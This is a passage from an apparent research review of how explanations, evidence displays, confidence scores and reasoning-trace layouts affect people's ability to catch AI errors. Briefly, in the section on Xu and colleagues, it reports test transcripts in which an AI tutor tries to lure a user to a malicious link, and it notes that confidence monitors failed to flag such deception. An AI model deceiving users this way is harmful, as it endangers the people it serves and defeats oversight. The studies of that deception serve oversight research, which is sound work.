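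New concepts slowed people down most, each adding about 6 seconds to the time they took to answer correctly, compared with about 1 second for each extra rule and about 2 seconds for each extra term in a rule's output. Repeating a condition had no significant effect. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept than when it was named and defined separately. For the invoice model, this suggests writing "digital file and known supplier" in full rather than defining "trusted document" and using that term in the rules. The team had expected the named version to be faster, and suggests that the extra lines may have made the explanation harder to scan.

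None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. This may be because the instructions put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over harder explanations. In pilot studies, people were much less accurate when asked to answer quickly or within a time limit. Explanations that take a long time to check may therefore be safe for a developer with plenty of time but cause errors for a clerk with a queue. The experimenters also kept only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed the practice questions and did not stall, so accuracy would probably be lower among less careful readers. None of the tasks involved spotting that a rule was wrong.

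*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) varied the number of concepts in explanations of an image classifier. Its 125 online participants looked at photographs of places. Those given concept explanations ticked the concepts they could see from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and the scores for four possible classes updated with each tick. Another group saw example images instead.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Model's output predicted correctly |
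|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images per class | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Increasing the number of concepts from 8 to 32 nearly tripled the time people took and made them overlook more of what was in the picture, without helping them predict the model's output. They took longer partly because they had to judge every concept themselves, which would be unnecessary if the system filled in the list. When asked which size they would prefer, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 per cent chose 64. The study recommends showing fewer than 32 concepts.

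People who build explanation methods have since adopted this recommendation as a target. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats 32 concepts as an upper limit and 8 as the best length for accuracy, and counts it as a success that most of its explanations have 8 concepts or fewer. The evidence doesn't support such a precise target. The limit of 32 is based largely on what participants said they preferred. They recognised concepts best with 8, but predicted the output about equally well with 8 and 32. They also never had to find a mistake by the model.

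In apartment experiments 1 and 2, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and the least accurate at estimating the prices of ordinary flats. The researchers had not predicted this and found it by looking back through the data, but it appeared in both experiments.

### When more explanation helped

One study of experienced users suggests the opposite. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) asked 30 data science practitioners to audit a model that predicted kidney injury in hospital patients with COVID-19. The practitioners judged whether the model's prediction was right for each of 12 patients, and it was wrong for half. For each patient, they first saw a feature attribution chart. The next screen added a what-if chart, which showed how the prediction would change if the most important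 variable changed, and the last screen added a second chart of each type. They could revise their answer after each screen.

Average accuracy rose from 52.2 per cent after one explanation to 65.8 per cent after all four. The share of answers given as "definitely" instead of "rather" also rose, from 23.1 to 35.3 per cent. But no control group spent the same time on the first chart alone, so some of the gain may have come from having longer to think. The share of "I don't know" answers fell by about 7.5 points, and if people had guessed instead, this would account for almost 4 of the 13.6 points gained in accuracy. Three experts had also chosen the patients from a larger set because they agreed on what the explanations showed, which made further explanations more likely to help.

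Even in this study, showing more did not always help. Average accuracy fell after the second screen for one patient and after the third for another. When the researchers asked about drawbacks, 15 of the 21 people who answered mentioned cognitive load, and 7 said that extra explanations could distract from the most important factors. These were opinions about a task in which most people had improved, so they do not show that overload caused errors.

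The result is compatible with the apartment experiments. The practitioners knew how to read the charts, only had to judge the model, and saw each new chart after dealing with the last. The participants pricing apartments were lay people who saw the whole display at once. A developer investigating a suspicious invoice is more like the practitioners, while a clerk working through a queue is closer to the people pricing apartments.

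### What to show by default

The apartment experiments support hiding coefficients by default from someone reviewing single cases. Lay people who didn't see the coefficients corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom flat more, and they still benefited from the model on ordinary flats. The screen should still show the facts of the case. Every version in the experiments showed all eight facts about the flat, including those the two-feature model ignored, so participants could always see the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms that signalled the anomaly. The accounts clerk's default screen should therefore keep "already paid: yes" and leave out the list of weights.

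*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) proposes explaining typical cases with a short list of factors by default and adding further factors only for outliers. For example, a bathroom might add $17,000 to the price of most houses, and a further $51,000 in large ones. Readers then have only the differences to learn. The method would not have exposed the fault in the apartment model, because it adds factors where the model's behaviour changes, and that model priced every bathroom in the same way. A short explanation with nothing added could even make the three-bathroom flat look typical. The paper's user studies tested how well people understood and remembered the explanations, not whether they caught faults.

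### Detail on request

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the internals until someone asks for them, which would seem to give both groups what they need, but none of their experiments included this design. People who can open the coefficients with a click may behave differently from people who never saw them.

The main objection to showing detail only on demand is that people ask for it when they already suspect something. *VizCopilot* (2025) describes a workplace chatbot that displays a map of the documents it draws on. It considered hiding the map until users asked for it, as several of them wanted, but kept it visible because users often don't realise that an answer needs checking. It also expected people to learn to read the map only if they saw it regularly.

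*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that exposes manipulation by chatbots. In a small study for it, people opened further detail when they wanted it, but did so less when reaching it took more effort. The designers settled on one compulsory notice, followed by optional explanations attached to the sentences they concerned. An accounts system could similarly open the evidence for a field when the clerk clicks on that field, instead of sending the clerk to a separate page.

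The closest test of the whole arrangement concerns *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks such as searching websites. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use an agent that displayed a full log of its actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. Participants found the log long and repetitive. Several looked beyond the final answer only if something in it seemed unlikely, the weakness that worried *VizCopilot*'s designers.

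The team then built an overview of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions that people could expand for details. In a final study, also with 12 participants, people found errors faster with the overview, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). Those who missed an error with the overview were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display (0.85). With so few participants these numbers are very uncertain, but so far the clearest benefit of an overview with optional detail is faster checking, and there is no reason to assume that it helps people catch more faults.

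### Flagging unusual inputs

A flag addresses the weakness of showing detail only on request, because it gives people a reason to look. Experiment 4 shows that a flag can work, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases automatically. But in their experiment, the researchers already knew which flats were unusual, so everyone in the warning group saw a warning on both of those flats and on no others. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of a perfect flag, and doesn't show how people would respond to one that missed cases or raised false alarms.

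An automatic flag for unusual inputs will miss some faults because a model can also be wrong on ordinary inputs. One ordinary test flat, with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet, sold for $2,530,000. The two-feature model priced it $560,000 too low, a bigger error in dollars than the $541,000 on the real flat with too many bathrooms. Nothing about the ordinary flat's layout would have triggered a warning. Similarly, a detector that compared suppliers and layouts would pass the pump invoice, because the supplier is known and the file is clean. It would flag the invoice only if it had learned that a new bill for a delivery already paid for is rare.

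When the flag misses a case, the analyst might check it as carefully as before. The flag then does no harm, but visible coefficients are still as likely to distract the analyst as they were to distract the people who got no warning in experiment 4. Worse, the analyst might take the absence of a flag as a sign that the case is sound. The experiment doesn't show which would happen, because the people who got no warnings didn't know that warnings existed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found higher confidence among people who missed errors, which makes the worse outcome plausible, although their interface was an overview and not a flag.

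How much this matters depends on how many faults the flag catches. The share of faulty cases that analysts find is

hit rate = s × f + (1 − s) × u

where s is the share of faulty cases that the system flags, f is the share of flagged faults that analysts catch, and u is the share of unflagged faults that they catch. Suppose, hypothetically, that clerks catch half of all faulty invoices with no flags, and 90 per cent of those with a flag. If the system flags 60 per cent of the faulty ones and clerks check the rest as well as before, they catch 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74 per cent. If they stop checking invoices without a flag, they catch 54 per cent, which is hardly better than having no flags. If the system then flags only half of the faulty invoices, they catch 45 per cent, and the company would be better off without it.

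The display's wording might affect how people treat unflagged cases. A clerk who reads "supplier and layout checked; payment history not checked" would know that the absence of a flag says nothing about payment history, whereas a clerk who sees a green tick would be more inclined to move on. The apartment experiments did not test this, because no one in them had to interpret a missing warning.

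## Choosing between evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence

A system that checks invoices could show a clerk the records it found, its reasoning about them, its verdict, and its confidence in that verdict. Showing all four may not be best, even though the clerk can ignore whatever doesn't help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a test in which people checking facts saw different parts of an AI assistant's output. On the cases where the assistant was least sure, people did best when they saw the evidence it had found but not its conclusions.

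### An assistant for checking facts

Participants judged whether individual sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from its replies to real users, and trained fact-checkers had already determined whether each was accurate. The anomaly is an inaccurate sentence, and a second AI system, the assistant, helps people find it. Over-reliance includes following the assistant when it rejects a true sentence or accepts a false one.

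The assistant splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out useful quotations, reasons about them and reaches a verdict. The team could show or hide each part of this output.

| Layer | What it contains | Example, for a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The assistant's queries and the pages it found, with short extracts | Results for "recommended daily value of vitamin c" |
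| Evidence | The quotations it selected, word for word, with links | 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg; adults need 40 mg a day |
| Reasoning | The claims in the sentence, with an explanation of why each is accurate or not | 100 g supplies more than a day's needs, so strawberries are a good source |
| Judgements | A verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence | Accurate |
| Confidence | Low, medium or high, with a percentage | High (95%) |

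To measure confidence, the team ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. The confidence score is the share of the remaining runs that reached this verdict.

The assistant was correct on 87.7 per cent of all the sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for individuals working without it. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was correct on only 60.5 per cent, while a majority vote of unassisted people was correct on 71.3 per cent. Letting people decide these 280 and the assistant decide the rest raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent. The 280 sentences are a hard test for any presentation, because the assistant does worse on them than the people it is helping.

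### Evidence alone and the full output

In the next wave, Jain and colleagues put people into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group had no assistance, one saw only the search results, and one saw the search results and the selected evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the evidence with reasoning, the judgements and the confidence score. The last group saw a debate between two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

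| What people saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence | No significant change | 84% | Significantly lower |
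| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45 per cent figure can be derived from the other two in its row and the assistant's accuracy of 60.5 per cent. The baselines in the first row apply only to this wave. The 71.3 per cent describes individuals, and only on sentences the assistant got right. It matches the majority-vote figure from the earlier wave by coincidence.

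Showing people the assistant's evidence without its verdict raised their accuracy by 8 points when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people working alone, probably because good quotations can still be useful when the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Unselected search results had no measurable effect on accuracy, and people who saw only these spent the longest on each sentence.

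Adding reasoning and judgements to the evidence gave the biggest gain when the assistant was right and the biggest loss when it was wrong. On sentences the assistant got wrong, people who saw these additions were accurate about 19 points less often than people who saw evidence alone, though both groups saw the same kind of quotations. This happened even though the display warned them that the assistant could be misleading and labelled each verdict as a prediction that might be incorrect.

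Showing a confidence score did not protect people from wrong judgements either. The score was never above 62 per cent for these 280 sentences, so it correctly indicated that the assistant was unsure. But when the judgement was wrong, people who saw the overall judgement and the score, without evidence or reasoning, did significantly worse than unassisted people (p = 0.042). People who saw only the judgement also seemed to do worse than unassisted people, but the difference was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the score made things worse.

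Showing the reasoning without the judgements is a possible compromise. It helped when the assistant was right. When the assistant was wrong, accuracy was lower than without assistance, though not significantly. An explanation of why a claim is accurate largely reveals the verdict, so removing the label may not change much. The debate avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help when the assistant was right. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the team had not trained the assistant to argue both sides, so a better debate might help more.

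The overall advantage of evidence is not certain. Its p-value against no assistance was 0.023, but a strict correction for nine comparisons with the same baseline would require a p-value below about 0.006. The accuracy figures also count both accepting a false sentence and rejecting a true one as errors, so they don't show how many false sentences each display helped people catch.

The best choice also depends on how often the assistant is right. Compared with showing evidence alone, showing reasoning and judgements raised accuracy by about 7 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, the fuller display would give higher average accuracy once the assistant was right more than about 74 per cent of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the assistant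 was more confident. But analysts would gain accuracy by agreeing more often with a reliable assistant, and they would still catch fewer of its mistakes.

### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues next repeated the evidence condition with 264 people, so that each sentence had enough ratings for a majority vote. They used these votes for the 280 sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the rest, which gave 91.3 per cent accuracy on the whole set, compared with 89.3 per cent with the unassisted votes from the first wave. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join the new group.

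By the last wave, the participants were more experienced at checking facts. Each of the four conditions had about 471 participants, some of whom took part in more than one. Unassisted participants now judged 74.1 per cent of the 280 sentences correctly, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full output with judgements and confidence reduced accuracy to 70.0 per cent (p = 0.004), while the same output without the confidence score had no significant effect.

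Experienced people may be able to find good evidence themselves, so the assistant's search would help them less, but its verdict could still mislead them. A company that tests a display on newly hired clerks should therefore test it again after they have used it for some months, because a display that helped at first may have stopped helping or begun to do harm.

### Two candidate answers instead of one verdict

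An assistant could also offer more than one possible answer, which might encourage people to compare them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini, which gave its two most likely answers to each question and a short explanation of each. The questions covered science, facts, logic puzzles, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The main analysis used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence.

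On the 46 questions the model got right, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy was 24.6 per cent with the suggestions and 19.3 per cent without, not a significant difference. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61.0 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to follow it.

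Some of the answers in that 61.0 per cent were correct, because the model's other candidate could be right when its main answer was wrong. In these cases, 22.0 per cent of the answers people adopted were correct, compared with 28.9 per cent of the answers from people who rejected the suggestions.

Xu and colleagues interpret their result as over-reliance. Yet Jain and colleagues described much the same pattern as ideal in the DeepMind experiment, where evidence improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and did not significantly change it when the AI was wrong. Their standard was whether assistance made people worse than they would have been alone, and by that standard the two candidate answers did no harm either. But people working alone got fewer than one in five of these questions right, so wrong suggestions could turn few correct answers into mistakes. That risk was much greater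 for the fact-checkers, who on their own correctly judged 61.5 per cent of the sentences that the assistant got wrong.

Xu and colleagues read through the questions and found that suggestions helped most when they were easy to check, for example when they gave people something to look for in a long story. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where people seemed to use the suggestions as a shortcut. People also tended to favour the first candidate, even when the second was correct.

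In another design from the same study, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people helped only with those on which the model had low confidence. This worked well for questions that needed several separate facts, but the answers were wrong for all 17 transcripts of possible deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link. The model divided the task into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An analyst who sees only the parts of a case that a model selects may never consider the most important question.

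### When checking is worth the effort

Verification cost offers an explanation for many of these results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal an error if there is one, L is the loss that catching the error would prevent, and c is the cost of the check.

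Suppose an average faulty payment costs the manufacturer €400, after suppliers have refunded most of the money, and a clerk's time costs €30 an hour. Searching the payment ledger takes ten minutes and finds nine in ten faults. If the system displays the relevant ledger entry, reading it takes 20 seconds and finds just as many. Reading the model's reasoning takes one minute but reveals only one in ten faults, because the reasoning rarely mentions earlier payments.

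| Check | Cost | Expected benefit if the clerk thinks 2% of approvals are wrong | Expected benefit if the clerk thinks 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the ledger | €5.00 | €7.20 | €3.60 |
| Read the ledger entry on the screen | €0.17 | €7.20 | €3.60 |
| Read the model's reasoning | €0.50 | €0.80 | €0.40 |

Searching the ledger is worth a clerk's time if the clerk expects 2 per cent of approvals to be wrong, but not if a confident verdict lowers that estimate to 1 per cent. Reading an entry on the screen is worthwhile at either rate, and remains so until the clerk expects fewer than about one approval in 2,000 to be wrong. A clerk can therefore trust the verdicts far too much and still have reason to make quick checks.

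In practice, people don't do this calculation, and the clerk's incentives may differ from the company's. If the clerk's manager counts the invoices processed each day, time spent checking lowers the clerk's count, while the company bears the loss from a bad payment.

The effort of checking can't fully explain the results of the DeepMind experiment. People with the full output could check the quotations as easily as people with evidence alone, but did much worse when the assistant was wrong. A visible verdict may lower p by making the output seem more trustworthy, and it also gives people an answer they can copy. Someone who sees only evidence has to read it, do their own research or guess. Making the evidence easy to check is therefore not enough if the display also makes it easy to answer without checking.

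This account also suggests why general warnings do so little. Telling a clerk that the system can make mistakes gives the clerk no reason to check one invoice more than another. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with false information from AI advisers, found weak and mixed effects for such warnings. In one study it covers, describing where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors. For the invoice model, "this system often misses repeat bills for the same delivery" would be a more useful warning than "check important information".

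There is less direct evidence that people make this trade-off. Blanchard and colleagues note that most studies measure whether people relied on an answer, and only infer whether they checked it. In the DeepMind experiment, every kind of assistance, including evidence, made people slower. People may have checked more because checking was easier, or they may just have had more to read.

Financial incentives have also produced conflicting results. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that over-reliance fell when people earned more for correct answers. Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, unassisted people scored 67.1 per cent with this bonus and 61.4 per cent without it. But people who saw reasoning and judgements still did significantly worse on these sentences than unassisted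 people offered the same bonus. This may be because more effort doesn't always help people notice the flaws in a plausible argument.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

The experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, where the difference between solving a problem and checking an answer is easy to see. In the first, 340 people had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, and this route went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

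Seeing the route made no difference to over-reliance in the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The team had expected a benefit in the medium-sized mazes too, but didn't find one. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result on two other tasks, judging whether reviews were positive or negative and answering logic questions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports that people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But they also did so when shown only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped.

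Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, reading that sentence settles the question. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, the reviewer may still have hated the film. To check, the person has to read the whole review, as they would have without the AI.

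Fok and Weld tested this idea by sorting 29 decision tasks from published studies. Explanations allowed verification in only five, and in all five the people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, which include the apartment experiments, 21 showed no such benefit. The remaining three did, but people had also done well without explanations. However, Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were known, and someone else might have classified a few of them differently.

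These findings can all be true because the tasks differ in what a person gains by reading the explanation. Explanations are unlikely to reduce over-reliance when reading them takes as much work as doing the task, or when they look convincing even if the answer is wrong, which fits the reviews and logic questions. They can reduce it when the task is laborious and the explanation makes errors easy to see, as in the large mazes. However, the experimenters guaranteed that every wrong route crossed a wall, whereas a language model's reasoning for a wrong answer may have no visible flaw.

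Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases. They accept that explanations of how a model works may still help developers debug it.

Some evidence can verify only one of the possible answers. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws a route through a wall, the route is invalid, but the maze may still have another way out. Similarly, a ledger entry showing an earlier payment for the pump delivery proves that the supplier has billed for it twice, but an empty search result doesn't prove that the company still owes the money. The earlier payment might be under a different invoice number or in an account that the system didn't search. The screen should therefore list what the search covered, so that the clerk can tell whether an empty result means anything.

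### Using confidence to choose cases

Jain and colleagues found the confidence score more useful for choosing which sentences people should check than for display. Sending people only the sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low raised accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent, before anyone had seen any assistance. A manufacturer could likewise send clerks the invoices on which the model's confidence is lowest.

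This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong and people can do better than the model on the cases they receive. Xu and colleagues gained much less from it across their wider range of questions, where combining human and AI answers raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. The AI was wrong and the majority of people right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Their study was also far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points.

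The method failed on the transcripts of possible deception, where the model was about as likely to be more confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. None of the 39 confidence measures that the team tried did much better than chance, so a low score could not have helped people find the model's mistakes. The invoice model might have the same problem, since it has learned to approve clean digital files and would probably be very confident about the pump invoice. Clerks who saw only low-confidence cases would then never see it. The manufacturer would also have to send them a random sample of high-confidence approvals to find out whether the model makes confident mistakes.

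## Choosing a format for step-by-step reasoning

To find out why a language model gave a wrong answer, a developer will often start by looking for the wrong step in its reasoning trace. The DeepMind results are a reason to hide reasoning from people who only have to accept or reject an uncertain answer, but someone diagnosing a fault in the reasoning has to read it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the layout of the reasoning makes the wrong step easier to find.

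### Four layouts for the same solution

The team took school maths word problems and showed each solution in one of four formats. The plain-text format showed the problem, the solution in paragraphs and the answer. The other three put the problem and a short list of its numbers on the left and the solution on the right, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

Interactive text showed one step at a time, with forward and back buttons. Interactive code showed each step as a line of pseudo-code, and readers could run through the lines while a panel updated the value of each variable. The interactive graph showed quantities as boxes, joined from left to right by operations, and also revealed one step at a time.

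The solutions had four to seven steps. There were nine types of planted error, including miscalculations, numbers miscopied from the problem, wrong operators, missing steps and invented facts. Each student used one format to review ten solutions, nine with an error (one of each type) and one correct. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, typed the number of the wrong step. There was no time limit. The analysis covers 125 students from two US universities, after the team excluded four who were unusually fast or slow.

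| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People were significantly more accurate with all three interactive formats than with plain text, on both measures of accuracy. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in how many solutions people judged correctly, and no two formats differed significantly in how long people took. These results warrant some caution because the paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12, for all three measures. At least two of these are probably mistakes, although the paper reports separate values for the comparisons between pairs of formats.

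The first column is also less informative than it looks. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90 per cent, better than the average in any format. A format that only made students more suspicious would also have raised this score. The study provides almost no evidence about false alarms, since each student saw only one correct solution. Students' success at locating the wrong step is better evidence, because being more suspicious doesn't by itself help them find it.

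### An error in the third step

Here is an invented problem of the same kind. A company orders 12 valves at €40 each. The supplier takes 10 per cent off the price of the valves and charges €15 for delivery. Three sites share the bill equally. How much does each site pay?

As plain text, a model's solution might read:

1. The valves cost 12 × €40 = €480.
2. The discount is 10 per cent of €480, which is €48.
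3. With delivery, the order comes to €480 + €15 = €495.
4. Each site pays €495 ÷ 3 = €165.

The arithmetic in every line is correct, but step 3 wrongly starts from the full price of the valves, ignoring the discount. The order should come to €480 − €48 + €15 = €447, or €149 for each site. To notice the error in the text, a reader at step 3 has to remember that the solution still needs the number from step 2.

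The same solution looks like this as a graph:

```
12 valves ──┐
            ├─ × ─> €480 ──┬──────────────┬─ + ─> €495 ──┬─ ÷ ─> €165
€40 each ───┘              │              │              │
                           │        €15 delivery      3 sites
             10% discount ─┴─ × ─> €48
```

Nothing leads out of the €48 box, which shows that the model worked out the discount but never used it. A reader can see this without doing any arithmetic or remembering the steps.

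A graph would help less with other errors. If the third step had read €480 + €15 = €505, the boxes and lines would look normal, and the reader would have to check the sum as before. If the model had left out the discount, the graph would show the omission only if it included the facts of the problem as well as the solution steps. "10% discount" would then appear as an unconnected box.

Omissions matter because readers are bad at noticing them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 online workers to each read one explanation of a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text, and to say whether the reasoning contained an error. The workers reported an error in 69 per cent of the explanations with a planted contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported an error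 in 15.5 per cent of the sound explanations. Omissions were the most common error the team found in unaltered reasoning from six models.

### What caused the gain

In the maths study, the graph raised accuracy in locating the wrong step by 19.1 percentage points over plain text, and interactive text raised it by 13.2. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore appeared without a graph. The graph may add a further gain, but the study was too small to establish this, so the results don't show that developers should draw graphs.

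Compared with plain text, interactive text added the list of numbers, the matching colours, the two-panel layout and the buttons for stepping through the solution, and any of these could have caused the gain. Interactive code was the only interactive format that did not restrict the reader to one step at a time, and people did about as well with it as with interactive text, so hiding the other steps may be unnecessary. The list of numbers and the colours are more likely causes, since all three successful formats had them.

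The list also changed the content of the display. Everything in it came from the problem, but it showed which numbers mattered, and readers could compare each step with it. A student looking for a miscopied number could check the solution against five short entries instead of rereading a paragraph.

Students' opinions are also inconclusive. They were most satisfied with the graph, found the code most engaging, and preferred interactive text for studying maths in future. Comparing plain text with and without the list and colours would be more useful, and a designer could build both versions in an afternoon. If the list accounts for most of the gain, a developer could add it to plain text instead of converting every trace into a graph.

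### Rewording and layout

Changing the wording did little to help AI judges in two experiments. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that a plausible justification made 14 AI judges less likely to reject wrong answers. The average drop was almost the same whether the justification was plain, step-by-step or deliberately persuasive (12.5 to 13.8 points). In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), AI judges missed many faults when the record they used lacked a relevant link, and rewording did not help them catch those faults.

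These results are compatible with the maths study. A reworded justification makes the same claims and leaves the reader with the same work to do. The interactive formats put the facts beside the claims and showed where each number came from, which made it easier for the students to do a check they could already do. Neither rewording nor a new layout can supply a missing fact. An AI judge may also benefit less from a better layout, because it doesn't get tired of scrolling or lose its place in a paragraph.

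Wording can still affect whether people report errors. Park and colleagues wrote their explanations in hedged, neutral or confident language (the confident version used phrases such as "without doubt"). Compared with neutral wording, confident wording lowered the odds that people reported an error by almost 40 per cent, which would reduce a detection rate of 50 per cent to about 38 per cent. This estimate covers both sound and flawed explanations, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. People's agreement with the model's verdict and their stated trust in the model stayed about the same, so a designer who measured only those would have missed the effect.

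Some changes in style may also help. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared eight styles of AI reply for people checking facts and found that several, including adversarial ones, improved accuracy. But adversarial replies probably differ in content as well as wording. People consistently preferred styles other than the ones they did best with.

### Longer traces

The maths solutions had at most seven steps, whereas a reasoning model can write hundreds of lines about a simple question. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used complete traces in *ReTrace*, taken from DeepSeek-R1, one of the few reasoning models whose full traces users can see. They also built a graph of boxes and arrows at first, but dropped it after a pilot with four experts. In dense traces, the lines crossed and readers had to search the screen for the next step.

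The team kept two simpler layouts, one with large blocks and one with a timeline. For both, a second language model divides the trace into phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and revising it, and giving the final answer. It also summarizes each phase in one sentence. Clicking on a summary opens more detailed summaries, and clicking on those opens the original text.

Eighteen people used both new layouts and the raw text, each format with a different problem. They tended to describe the model's strategy better with the new layouts (median score 1.5 out of 2) than with the raw text (1.0). They also reported less effort with the new layouts, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of them. But many of the differences in comprehension were not significant. The clearest difference was in estimating how much of the trace the model spent on checking, which the new layouts displayed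 directly.

The layouts did not make people faster or better at judging whether the model's answer was right. With raw text, 17 of the 18 participants judged it correctly, so there was almost no room for improvement. The study supports using phases and summaries to navigate a long trace, but it does not show whether they help people find errors in it.

In two of the three traces, checking and revising took up 65 and 88 per cent of the steps. Some participants noticed that the model had solved the problem before this phase began. Collapsing the repeated checks by default could save a developer a lot of reading, as long as the display still shows any point where the model changed its answer.

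The length of a reasoning trace reveals little about its quality. According to *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), longer traces from one model were more often wrong, mainly because the model wrote more when a problem was hard. When the researchers compared traces that followed the same plan at different lengths, the link between length and accuracy almost disappeared for reasoning models. Unusual length might help a developer choose which cases to look at first, but it is not evidence of careful work or of a mistake.

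### Full traces and summaries

Often the designer cannot show the full trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give users what appears to be a summary instead. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared full traces with summaries. The participants were high school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each participant judged eight DeepSeek-R1 answers, four right and four wrong, to very hard science and maths questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

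| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a full trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, and people who saw a summary accepted slightly fewer. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and summaries can hinder people from spotting wrong answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily explain the differences between groups, including the apparent advantage of giving arguments on both sides. It is safer to conclude that neither the trace nor its summary helped people catch many errors, and that the data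 can't show which is better.

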